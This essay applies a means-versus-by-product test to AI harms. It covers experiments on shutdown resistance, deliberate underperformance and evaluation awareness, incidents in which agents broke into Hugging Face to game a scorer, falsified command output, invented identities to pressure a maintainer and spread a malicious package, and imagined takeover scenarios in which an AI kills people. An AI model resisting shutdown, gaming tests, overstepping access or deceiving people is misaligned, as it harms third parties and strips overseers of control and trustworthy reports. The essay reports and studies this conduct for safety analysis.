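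We would learn more by telling the model that his deputy will carry out the replacement whatever happens to him. If the model then doesn't cancel the alert, his death or absence was probably a means of avoiding replacement. If it still cancels the alert, we should look for another goal or a habit. We could also run a version in which he is safe but nobody can reach him until the replacement date has passed. A model that needed only his absence would have no reason to cancel the alert in that version either. This is the closeness problem again, but here we can test the two descriptions, his death and his absence, separately.

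None of this is possible unless the model misbehaves at baseline. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) re-ran the blackmail and espionage scenarios with newer models. The models clearly refused to leak the files in the espionage scenario, and they refused or hedged in the blackmail scenario. Its authors had planned for this and treated the result as uninformative about the method they wanted to test. They call for harder and less public scenarios, since a model may behave well in a famous test but not elsewhere.

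### Twelve changes at once

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They built 11 environments, each giving a model an opportunity to do something its users would not want, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, varying 12 features independently and at random so that they could estimate the effect of each one while the others varied.

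UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports effects as odds ratios. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so a rate of 60 per cent has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. In our invented result, making the harm certain reduces the odds of deletion from 1.5 to 0.14, a ratio of 11 to 1. The real effects were far smaller. Giving the model a goal and setting up a conflict with its users each changed the rate of unwanted behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5.

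Even these effects are hard to interpret. Goal conflict had its largest effect on the Claude 4.5 models, mainly in an environment where a user asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Järviniemi and colleagues counted not sending the email as unwanted behaviour. These models almost always sent it when there was no conflict, but when there was one they often asked the user to clarify first, which is arguably sensible. When the researchers left out this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and conflicts on the more capable half of the models shrank considerably.

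One of the 12 features is whether the unwanted act could achieve its purpose. Runs in which it could not came close to ruling the harm out. For example, a model might fail to send a message when the user was due to meet the recipient later that day and could pass on the information in person. If the models had been acting to keep the information from the recipient, they should have misbehaved much less in those runs. The difference was small, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that consequences were not strongly driving the behaviour.

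They also give reasons for caution. They didn't measure whether the models understood that the act would fail, and the clues were often subtle, whereas they often described the conflicts and threats over several paragraphs. By our table, the result would fit a by-product, but also a habit or a clue that the model overlooked. This is a reason to check what the system believes before we compare the rates.

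The experiment also guards against mistaking a chance drop in misbehaviour for an effect of the change being tested, which could happen in almost any test of this kind. Researchers often see no misbehaviour at first and rewrite the scenario until some appears. Suppose they try 20 wordings that all have a true misbehaviour rate of 30 per cent and run each one 20 times. By luck alone, the highest observed rate would probably be close to 50 per cent. If they then rerun that wording without the threat, the rate will probably fall to about 30 per cent even if the threat made no difference.

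Recording a fresh baseline would correct for luck. But a wording tuned to produce misbehaviour under threat may also produce less of it once the threat is gone, simply because nobody tuned it for that version. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their rewrites on random mixtures of the 12 features and on randomly chosen models. They accept that the scenarios remain artificial and that the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

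### Staying on, or finishing the sums

Confusion over instructions can also look like intention. Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, had reported that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examines whether this was self-preservation. In a similar environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro received several problems and then a message that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. If it complied, it couldn't submit its answers.

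The interpretability team changed the instructions step by step and ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| Same priority, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

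The team counted any other next step as a failure to comply, even a brief look around, so the 7 per cent figure does not mean the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the clear instructions, and in all 500 runs where the shutdown came after the task. No failures in 1,000 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and none in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

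The last row of the table is the most useful for sorting ends from means, because staying on no longer helps with the maths once the answers are in. A model that strongly wanted to stay on for its own sake would still resist shutdown at that point, unlike one that wanted only to finish the problems. The result therefore suggests that staying on was a means, as it was for the coffee robot. The model's written reasoning fits this too. When it failed to comply with the instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or keep its progress.

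The clearer instructions give weaker evidence about what the model wanted before. Telling a model that shutdown comes first changes what it is trying to do, much as naming C-4 may have done. A model with a mild wish to keep running might still obey a clear order. Google DeepMind allows for this and concludes only that the environment is too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference.

Clear instructions have not always worked as well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses Palisade's follow-up experiments, in which xAI's Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 67 per cent of runs after the researchers told it to allow shutdown even if that interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

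In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, a critic argued that the team had explained away the interesting part. Remaining switched on is useful for nearly any task, he wrote, so a more capable system will infer this more often, and nobody can write an instruction for every case. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a model pursuing only its current task and gave no sign of a general drive to survive.

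Both positions are compatible with the view that staying on was a means in this experiment. They differ over how often it will be a means in other tasks, which the experiment can't settle. That it was a means here still matters to somebody who has to fix the system, because letting the model submit its answers before the shutdown was enough to stop the resistance, but would not be enough for a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake.

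### Finding out which change did the work

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Gerson and Aditya, 2026) reports a similar confusion in a test of deliberate underperformance. Before an arithmetic test, a model read that if it scored above 50 per cent, its developers would not deploy it and would remove some of its knowledge. The model, DeepSeek R1, scored 50 per cent or less in 60.5 per cent of runs, although it could answer nearly every question correctly. At first sight, it was failing on purpose to protect itself.

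R1's written reasoning suggested something else. The instructions said the user wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often concluded that the user was asking it to score low. The researchers removed that sentence, made the document longer, and moved the rule about scores to a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied. R1's rate of low scores fell to 4.2 per cent, and o3's fell from 31.6 per cent to zero.

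Gerson and Aditya conclude that the models had misunderstood the user and did not care enough about deployment to underperform. This seems likely for R1, whose reasoning they could read, but less certain for o3, whose full reasoning they could not see. The changes may also have made the penalty easier to overlook, and a model that doesn't notice a penalty won't try to avoid it. Making one change at a time would help, as would asking the model in separate runs what will happen if it scores well.

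*Why did my model do that?*, a companion study by Aditya and Gerson, shows how much harder the job becomes when a model has several reasons. The researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a model from China's Moonshot AI, to improve a company's email asking investors for money. In the company's files, Kimi found a legal review revealing that the main client used the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed this to the investors in 65 per cent of runs. When the researchers replaced the review with dull material, it never did.

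They then removed one possible reason at a time. Removing the ethical content cut disclosure to 35 per cent, about three times the effect of any other single change. Disclosure fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several reasons together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it reduced disclosure from 18 to 13 per cent once other reasons were gone. We would expect this when one reason can substitute for another, as with the man who returned the lost wallet.

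Changing the email's recipient changed how often Kimi disclosed the surveillance. It did so in 88 per cent of runs when writing to the company's board, 29 per cent when writing to a reporter, 23 per cent when writing to a regulator and 11 per cent when writing to landlords. If Kimi had wanted only to stop the surveillance, we would expect it to tell the regulator at least as often as the board. The pattern suggests that it also wanted to protect people with money at stake, a reason its own explanations had not made clear.

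Aditya and Gerson call such changes their most effective way to check a hypothesis, but add that it is hard to know what a change actually affects. They recommend reading the model's reasoning to find possible explanations, then testing those explanations with several methods. *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, follows a similar order in six environments, starting with hypotheses about why the model acted.

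### When the system suspects a test

All these experiments assume that the system treats the scenario as real. A system that thinks nobody can get hurt has less reason to avoid the harm, and a system that thinks somebody is grading it may behave better than usual. In either case, its behavior in the test could differ from its behavior in real use.

Suspicion of a test distorts the comparison most when it differs between versions. Suppose our email agent never deletes the warning when it suspects a test, but deletes it in two thirds of all other runs, whether or not the harm is certain. If it suspects a test in 10 per cent of baseline runs, it deletes the warning in 60 per cent of them. If the odd notice about the filter raises suspicion to 40 per cent, deletions fall to 40 per cent. We might take this drop of 20 points as evidence that the harm was intended, even though settling the harm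 had made no difference. Suspicion would have to reach 82 per cent to explain the whole drop to 12 per cent. We should therefore report how often the system suspects a test in each version, as well as how often it misbehaves.

AISI's experiment suggests that changing what is settled can also change whether the system believes the scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for signs of suspicion in the models' written reasoning. They found that whether the unwanted act could succeed affected the Claude 4.5 models' suspicion about as much as goal conflicts and threats did. Claude Opus 4.5 clearly voiced suspicion in 5 per cent of runs and possibly did so in another 25 per cent. The combined share ranged from 2 per cent in one environment to 69 per cent in another. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it reached 91 per cent in an environment where the model had to check whether copies of itself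 had cheated in a test. For the older Claude Opus 4.1, it was about 9 per cent overall.

In Google DeepMind's experiment, 33 per cent of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply included output raising the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the instruction to allow shutdown, there were fewer failures, and the share among them was 89 per cent. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve what the model took to be the real problem.

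Suspecting a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Kimi K2.5 voiced suspicion in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, and it disclosed at nearly the same rate in those runs as in the others. Aditya and Gerson suggest that it had noticed the setting was artificial but hadn't worked out what they were measuring, so it would have had no obvious way to game the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who also found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test.

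However, what a model writes is only a partial guide to whether it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested distinguished internally between evaluation and ordinary use, in at least some layers. A model could therefore detect a test without mentioning it. Excluding the runs in which a system voices suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because it may have been suspicious in other runs without writing so.

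Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings could repeat all five versions with the same adjustment and see whether the pattern holds. Outside evaluators often lack that access, and at least one has declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise too often that it was being evaluated.

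## Judging an incident from its records

Once a harm has happened, we can't settle it in advance and watch whether the system changes course. We have to infer what the system would have done from its records, usually a log of its actions and its written reasoning. We can only sometimes rerun part of the incident. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

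Sometimes the change an experimenter would have made happens during the incident itself. A password stops working, somebody else gets the result first, or the target turns out to be useless. Each of these changes what the system can gain from the harm, so what the system does next is often the best evidence in the log of whether it intended the harm.

### Signs to look for

Four kinds of behaviour are especially useful:

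- The system checked whether the harm had occurred. A system whose plan needs a harm has to know whether it happened, though it might also check in order to prevent it.
- The system tried again when the harm did not occur. A new method is better evidence than a repeat of the old one.
- The system passed over a harmless route to its goal. This matters only if it knew about the route and expected it to work about as well.
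- The system stopped once its goal was met. If it could easily have done more harm and didn't, the harm was probably not an end.

Persistence is evidence only about the result the system was trying to reach. An agent that tries ten ways to open a door is aiming to open it, but it may have no use for the alarm that goes off when it succeeds.

METR has also proposed asking whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The answer could help separate ends from means, since an agent that wants a harm for its own sake has a reason to cause more of it. But the question was outside the scope that METR and OpenAI agreed on for the Hugging Face investigation.

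### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string called the flag. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents came to share an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, taking control of some of its servers and reading private data.

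They apparently wanted to pass the benchmark. They already had a way to produce the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flags the wrong way. They hoped to find out from Hugging Face how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI had set up no such check, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. This doesn't affect the verdict, because we judge a plan by what the agent believed when it acted.

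METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
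| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI agents picked one main motive for each case, they chose getting at the scorer for about 60 per cent and getting at solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and it found the two motives hard to tell apart.

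Without the access to private data, nearly all of these reasons disappear. The order of events fits this. On 10 July, agents asked for access to some of the private datasets. A few got it, while others had no reply or wanted datasets they could not request. The next morning, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work and joined in. The agents were also using stolen passwords, so the requests were not innocent, but the requests still suggest that the agents wanted the data and did not care much how they got it.

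We have less evidence about what the agents would have done if the data had reached them without a break-in. In the nearest thing to a natural experiment, one of the coordinating agents sent others to check whether Hugging Face's servers also hosted the programs that the agents had to exploit, which might have let them swap in easier ones. They found no connection, and the coordinating agent then seemed to give up on the attack. That is what we would expect if the break-in was a means. But METR points out that the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

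Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that an agent using the break-in as a means would go quiet after such news 80 per cent of the time, and an agent that wanted the break-in for its own sake would do so 10 per cent of the time. Going quiet would then multiply the odds that the break-in was a means rather than an end by eight. Now suppose there was also an even chance that the run was about to finish, in which case either agent would go quiet. The chances of going quiet become 90 and 55 per cent, and the odds are multiplied by only about 1.6.

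A few agents held back from doing more damage. One had a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to do so, although it continued the attack. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset because this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). METR found that such scruples rarely limited what the agents did, but they are still evidence against the idea that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face.

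METR discusses the agents' motives but does not sort the harms, so the classification here is our own. The agents intended to break in and read private data as a means to passing the benchmark. The disruption and cost to Hugging Face were by-products. We can be confident that the break-in was a means for the agents as a group, but less confident about any one agent, because many had no clear idea how the attack would help and only hoped to find something interesting.

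The agents that joined late pose a further difficulty. An agent that saw hundreds of others already at work could expect the break-in to go ahead without it. If it did, then under Ward and colleagues' definition it intended only what it expected to add, such as access to one more server, and not the break-in as a whole. One agent justified itself by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The definition is a poor way to share out blame among 700 agents, but it does show that removing one late joiner would have changed little.

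Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, so their goal went beyond their own scores. If an engineer let such an agent pass its own task, it might keep attacking to help the others.

### The false identities

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cyber security challenge that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

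The harm to sort is the attempted deception of the maintainer, and the apparent goal was to solve the challenge. The plan would have failed without the deception, because the agent needed the maintainer's approval and could not expect to get it honestly. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Nobody guaranteed the agent approval, so we can't see what it would have done in that case. But the invented people had no apparent use except to help win approval, so an agent that was sure of approval would have had no reason to invent them.

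By our sorting, therefore, the agent intended the deception as a means, and this verdict deserves high confidence. AISI calls the deception "a by-product of pursuing the task", but by this it means that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

AISI's evidence on harmless routes is harder to interpret. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But it behaved similarly in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. If it knew that the intended route would work, choosing deception would suggest that it found deception easier or saw little reason to avoid it. But a model can also misjudge correct instructions, in which case it did not knowingly pass over a harmless route.

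It is much less certain that the agent intended to deceive a real person. The software developer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical report as saying that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its actions affected real people. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, Mythos 5 found the project by searching for names from the fictional scenario, and a few coincidences led it to conclude that two unrelated developers were part of the exercise. If so, it was like McMahan's pilot, who did not know that he was bombing his cousins. The agent intended to deceive whoever controlled the project, but the evidence does not show that it intended to deceive someone it took to be real. Even if it knew the maintainer was real, its plan would have worked just as well on a fictional one.

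The project's users were also at risk. Chaos Labs reports that earlier versions of the code could have compromised developers or users who ran it, while the final version relied on an address inside the test network. This suggests the agent was looking for a way into the simulated target and had no use for other people's computers, so any harm to those people would have been a by-product. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* adds that, according to AISI, the model held back from more extensive hacking. Both reports are second-hand, and the restraint may have come from the model's safety training rather than its plan, so this verdict deserves only moderate confidence.

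### The package that ran on 15 systems

In the third incident, the same act had a by-product that the agent later used. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six where Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet accessible.

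Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent that company's passwords to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

We should judge the publication and the later use of the passwords separately. When Mythos 5 published the package, it did not know the security company existed. If the fictional company had installed the package and none of the 15 systems had, the plan would still have worked. If the package had been certain to run on those 15 systems, Mythos 5 would still have needed to reach the fictional company. Both counterfactuals suggest that running on the 15 systems was a by-product. Anthropic likewise states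 that the model did not directly target the security company.

Mythos 5 tried and failed several times to get an account with the registry before it succeeded. Its persistence is good evidence that it intended to publish the package, but not evidence about whether it wanted strangers to install it.

The verdict on the 15 systems deserves only moderate confidence, because Mythos 5 may have been willing to use any system that installed the package. When automated scanners began installing it, Mythos 5 took them for scripted parts of the exercise. If it planned from the start to collect passwords from anyone who installed the package, then compromising the security company was one of the ways it hoped the plan would succeed, and so was a means.

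Once the passwords arrived, Mythos 5 used them to go further, apparently still in search of the flag. That step would have failed without the access the passwords gave, and Mythos 5 would not have needed them if it had already had that access. So by then it intended to get into the company's systems as a means, although it seems to have believed that the company was fictional. These verdicts are also our own, except for the remark about targeting, which is Anthropic's.

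| Harm | Verdict | Confidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in and reading of private data at Hugging Face | Means | High for the group, lower for each agent | Agents carrying on after they had all they needed to pass |
| Disruption and cost to Hugging Face | By-product | Moderate | Agents choosing a more damaging method for no practical gain |
| Attempted deception of the maintainer | Means | High | Another use for the invented people |
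| Attempted deception of someone believed to be real | Evidence insufficient | None either way | Reasoning about who the maintainer was, written before the first contact |
| Package running on 15 systems | By-product | Moderate | An early plan to exploit any system that installed it |
| Use of the security company's passwords | Means | Fairly high | Use of the passwords for something unrelated to the flag |

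### How far to trust the written reasoning

Many of these verdicts rely on what the agents wrote while they worked. A model's written reasoning may be our best record of what it expected, but it can leave out reasons that affected its behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions and looked at the cases where a model used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

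If an agent writes down a plan and then follows it, we have good evidence that it had that plan, but its failure to mention a reason is only weak evidence that the reason played no part. METR found many passages in which agents admitted that the attack was outside their task, but only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from humans. We should give more weight to the admissions than to the scarcity of reasoning about hiding.

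The agents in the Hugging Face attack also had little apparent reason to disguise their thoughts. They worked hard to alter the record of their actions because they thought the scorer would read it, but they seemed unconcerned that the scorer might read their reasoning too. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning. A model that was trained on its reasoning might learn to leave out incriminating thoughts.

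An agent may also reason its way to a belief because the belief lets it continue. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because its systems gave the year as 2026, and it never reconsidered. It may have been honestly mistaken, since its instructions also said it was in a simulation. But the belief also removed the only objection the model had raised.

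We can test a stated belief by looking for a point where acting on it would require the agent to give something up. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model had treated the computers it reached as part of the exercise. It then noticed that one of them was unrelated to the challenge, concluded that it was real and stopped. Acting on that belief meant giving up its target, so the belief is easier to credit. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, continued its attack in all four runs in which it recognised that a system was real, though in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. This makes it risky to assume that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known the truth. Anthropic warns that the incidents, which involved three different models, were not a controlled comparison.

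The logs of what agents did can be unreliable too. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which agents had falsified the output of some of their commands. All the cases it found were obvious, small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. When a verdict depends on one action, we should therefore look for a record the agent could not have changed, such as the victim's logs.

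Few investigators will be able to read every record. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled its investigators. A sensible precaution is to have people read the passages on which the verdict depends, along with a random sample of those that the AI reader left out.

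A judge with no stake in the answer also helps. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and AISI was assessing its own test. Both planned independent reviews by METR.

### When disapproval affects the verdict

A judge may call a by-product intentional simply because it was bad. In Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment, people read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and wants only the profits. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of these readers, 82 per cent said he had harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally.

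The chairman's plan is the same in both stories. He would have made his profits whatever happened to the environment, so both effects are by-products. Philosophers disagree about whether the people in the experiment made a mistake or were using "intentionally" in a sense that properly includes blame. Either way, an engineer who inferred the chairman's plan from their answer would wrongly expect him to look for other ways to harm the environment.

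We can guard against this by making the same switch as Knobe. We keep the agent's beliefs, goal and actions, replace the harm with something neutral or good, and see whether our verdict changes. Suppose the package had repaired a fault on the 15 systems while Mythos 5 was trying to reach the fictional company. We would hardly say Mythos 5 had set out to repair strangers' computers, so we should not say it set out to attack them, unless we have evidence that it planned to use those computers. Now suppose the invented people had been urging the maintainer to accept a genuine improvement. The agent would still have needed him to believe they were real, so the verdict that it intended to deceive him does not depend on our disapproval of the code.

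It also helps to divide the work between two people. One can sort the harms using a record of what the agent knew and did, with the victims' names and losses removed. The other can then decide how serious the harms were and who should answer for them. If an AI system does the sorting, we should give it both versions of the story as well, since finetuned models can show the same bias as people.

The switch can also show that a verdict is too lenient. Mythos 5 thought the whole thing was an exercise, but that doesn't make its use of the security company's passwords unintentional. If the company's scanner had sent back a harmless clue and Mythos 5 had followed it to another machine, everyone would readily say that it had used the clue on purpose.

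## Applying the test to imagined catastrophes

We can't read the logs of an imagined catastrophe or rerun it. We know only what the author tells us about the system's goal and knowledge, and many authors give only enough detail to explain why everybody dies. The test is still useful because very different plans can lead to the same ending.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that an AI system far more capable than people would probably kill everyone, and that it wouldn't need to be hostile to do so. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares this to how people treat orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but we destroy their forests because we want the land.

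A system that isn't hostile could still kill people, either because its plan needs them to die or as a by-product of that plan. *The Problem*, published by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president, uses one comparison of each kind. The chess program Stockfish captures its opponent's pieces without hating them, because capturing them helps it win, so the captures are a means. Builders crush the crabgrass on a construction site because it happens to be growing there, so its loss is a by-product.

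The book gives several reasons an AI might kill people, and each also needs its own verdict. People have weapons and could build a rival AI, so the system might try to disarm them. Its industry could give off enough heat to make Earth uninhabitable. It could burn living things as fuel and use the atoms in human bodies. The scenarios below cover these reasons, then add a system that kills to extract concessions and one that values suffering.

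### Industry that makes Earth uninhabitable

In MIRI's version, a system that thinks much faster than people builds machinery that copies itself. The machinery's waste products and heat could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

The variables are how fast the system builds, how hot Earth gets, whether people die, and how many resources the system ends up with. The speed of building affects both the heat and the resources, and the heat kills people, but their deaths don't affect the resources. If everyone survived in cooled shelters, the system would end up with just as many resources. If everyone were certain to die anyway, it would still gain by building quickly. The deaths are therefore a by-product, whether or not the system foresaw them.

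We can also estimate what the system would lose by sparing people. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an indifferent system would kill everyone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that keeping Earth liveable would probably delay the system by about a month. If the system expects to run for a billion years and values each year equally, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 12 billion of that value. It would therefore accept the delay if it gave human survival even slightly more weight than that.

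Christiano points out that if the system is competing with another AI, a lead of a few days could win it a much larger share of everything. The deaths would still be a by-product, but a slight concern for people would no longer be enough to prevent them.

The test gives the opposite result if we describe the harm as "people lost their farmland". A system that builds on farmland needs the land, so taking it is a means, while the famine that follows is a by-product. Soares imagines a similar case on a larger scale, where a system encloses the sun to collect its energy and Earth freezes. Taking the sunlight is a means, and the cold is a by-product.

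### Human bodies as raw material

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summarises a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI's final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. It turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into material for computing.

The variables are whether the system takes a person's body apart, whether the person dies, and how much computing material the system gets. If the person were certain to die somewhere out of reach, the system would still lack the material in their body. If it were certain to get the same amount of material without touching anyone, it would have no reason to take the body apart. Taking bodies apart is therefore a means, but on the strict reading the deaths are a by-product, so the verdict depends on which of the two we call the harm.

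This distinction may be less perverse than it seems, even though people ordinarily wouldn't survive being taken apart. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Philosophers could argue about whether those people had survived, but the AI would have its computing material either way.

This harm might be very easy to prevent, even though it is intended rather than a by-product. All living human bodies together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, or about one part in 15 trillion of Earth's mass. Soares argues that a completely indifferent system would take even this small amount, because it can harvest the sun and the biosphere too, as long as each yields more energy than collecting it uses. By the same reasoning, a very small disadvantage would be enough to make it leave people alone.

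Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase a system's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He argues that with so little to gain, the outcome depends mostly on whether the system has even a slight preference for or against people surviving. Soares argues in his original post that making a system care a little is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals, and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* also argues that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. In his reply to Christiano, Soares calls it moderately likely that a system would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he doesn't count it as sparing people if the system replaces them with an improved imitation. Sorting the harms doesn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the system would value.

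### People who might get in the way

Soares has another reason to expect an indifferent system to kill. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. The system would kill people to stop them from building a rival, and so keep control. If people certainly couldn't build one, the system would have no reason of this kind to kill them, so the deaths are a means.

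The verdict changes for most victims if we consider them separately instead of describing the harm as "everyone died". The plan needs only the deaths of people who could build a rival or help someone else build one. A shepherd without a computer poses no such threat, and neither does an infant, unless the system is planning decades ahead. If the system uses an indiscriminate weapon, it kills the engineers as a means and everyone else as a by-product.

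The system would have no need to kill if it had a better way to prevent a rival. Soares doubts that it would find one, because he thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them from ever building one. A commenter on his post replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take relatively few resources. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to less than one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources.

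If we accept Christiano's figures and count serious trouble as the loss of everything, the system would lose at most about a billionth of its resources by sparing people. A system that valued their survival more than that would spare them. An indifferent one would still kill them if it would lose less by doing so. Christiano thinks this motive for killing matters more for weak systems, which may find it hard to make themselves safe any other way.

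Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly separates deaths that help an AI take or keep power from deaths that its industrial expansion would cause. Failed attempts to take power could also kill many people, and we would again judge those deaths by what the system expected when it acted.

If a system has several of these reasons at once, examining them one at a time can mislead us, as it did with the man who returned the wallet. A system that was sure nobody could build a rival might still kill everyone to use their atoms, or by overheating the planet, in which case removing the threat of a rival would save nobody.

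### Deaths threatened and carried out

Christiano suggests that weak AI systems might make and carry out threats to get people to back down. In an invented example, a system demands that several governments hand over their data centres, and threatens to release a lethal pathogen in a city in any country that refuses. One government refuses, and the system releases the pathogen.

In this scenario, an AI system threatens to kill people unless several governments concede, and one refuses. The variables are whether each government believes the threat, whether the system kills, and whether the governments concede. When the system makes the threat, it has no use for any deaths and would prefer every government to concede. After the refusal, the deaths help because they convince the other governments. If those governments were already certain to concede, the system would gain nothing by killing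 anyone, so the deaths are a means. Under the strict test, they no longer count as a means if we separate "people died" from "people appeared to die", because a convincing fake would have worked just as well.

The case is harder when carrying out the threat can no longer convince anyone. Suppose the system threatens only one government, whose experts can inspect its program and see whether it would carry out the threat. The government gives in 90 per cent of the time if the system would kill, and 50 per cent if it is bluffing. A concession has a value of 10 to the system, and killing has a value of −2. A policy of carrying out the threat therefore has an expected value of (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 2) = 8.8, while bluffing has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The system adopts the first policy, the government refuses anyway, and the system kills.

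If we guarantee the deaths under the bluffing policy, the policy is still worth no more than 5, because the experts can see that the system is bluffing. The deaths are therefore a by-product under the guarantee test. But the system chose a city and released a pathogen there, and it would have tried again if the first release had failed. By Bratman's standards, it intended to kill. We should record that the system hoped to get its concession by being willing to kill, and that it set out to kill once it was refused. A system that reconsidered after the refusal would have stopped, since killing would leave it 2 worse off and gain it nothing.

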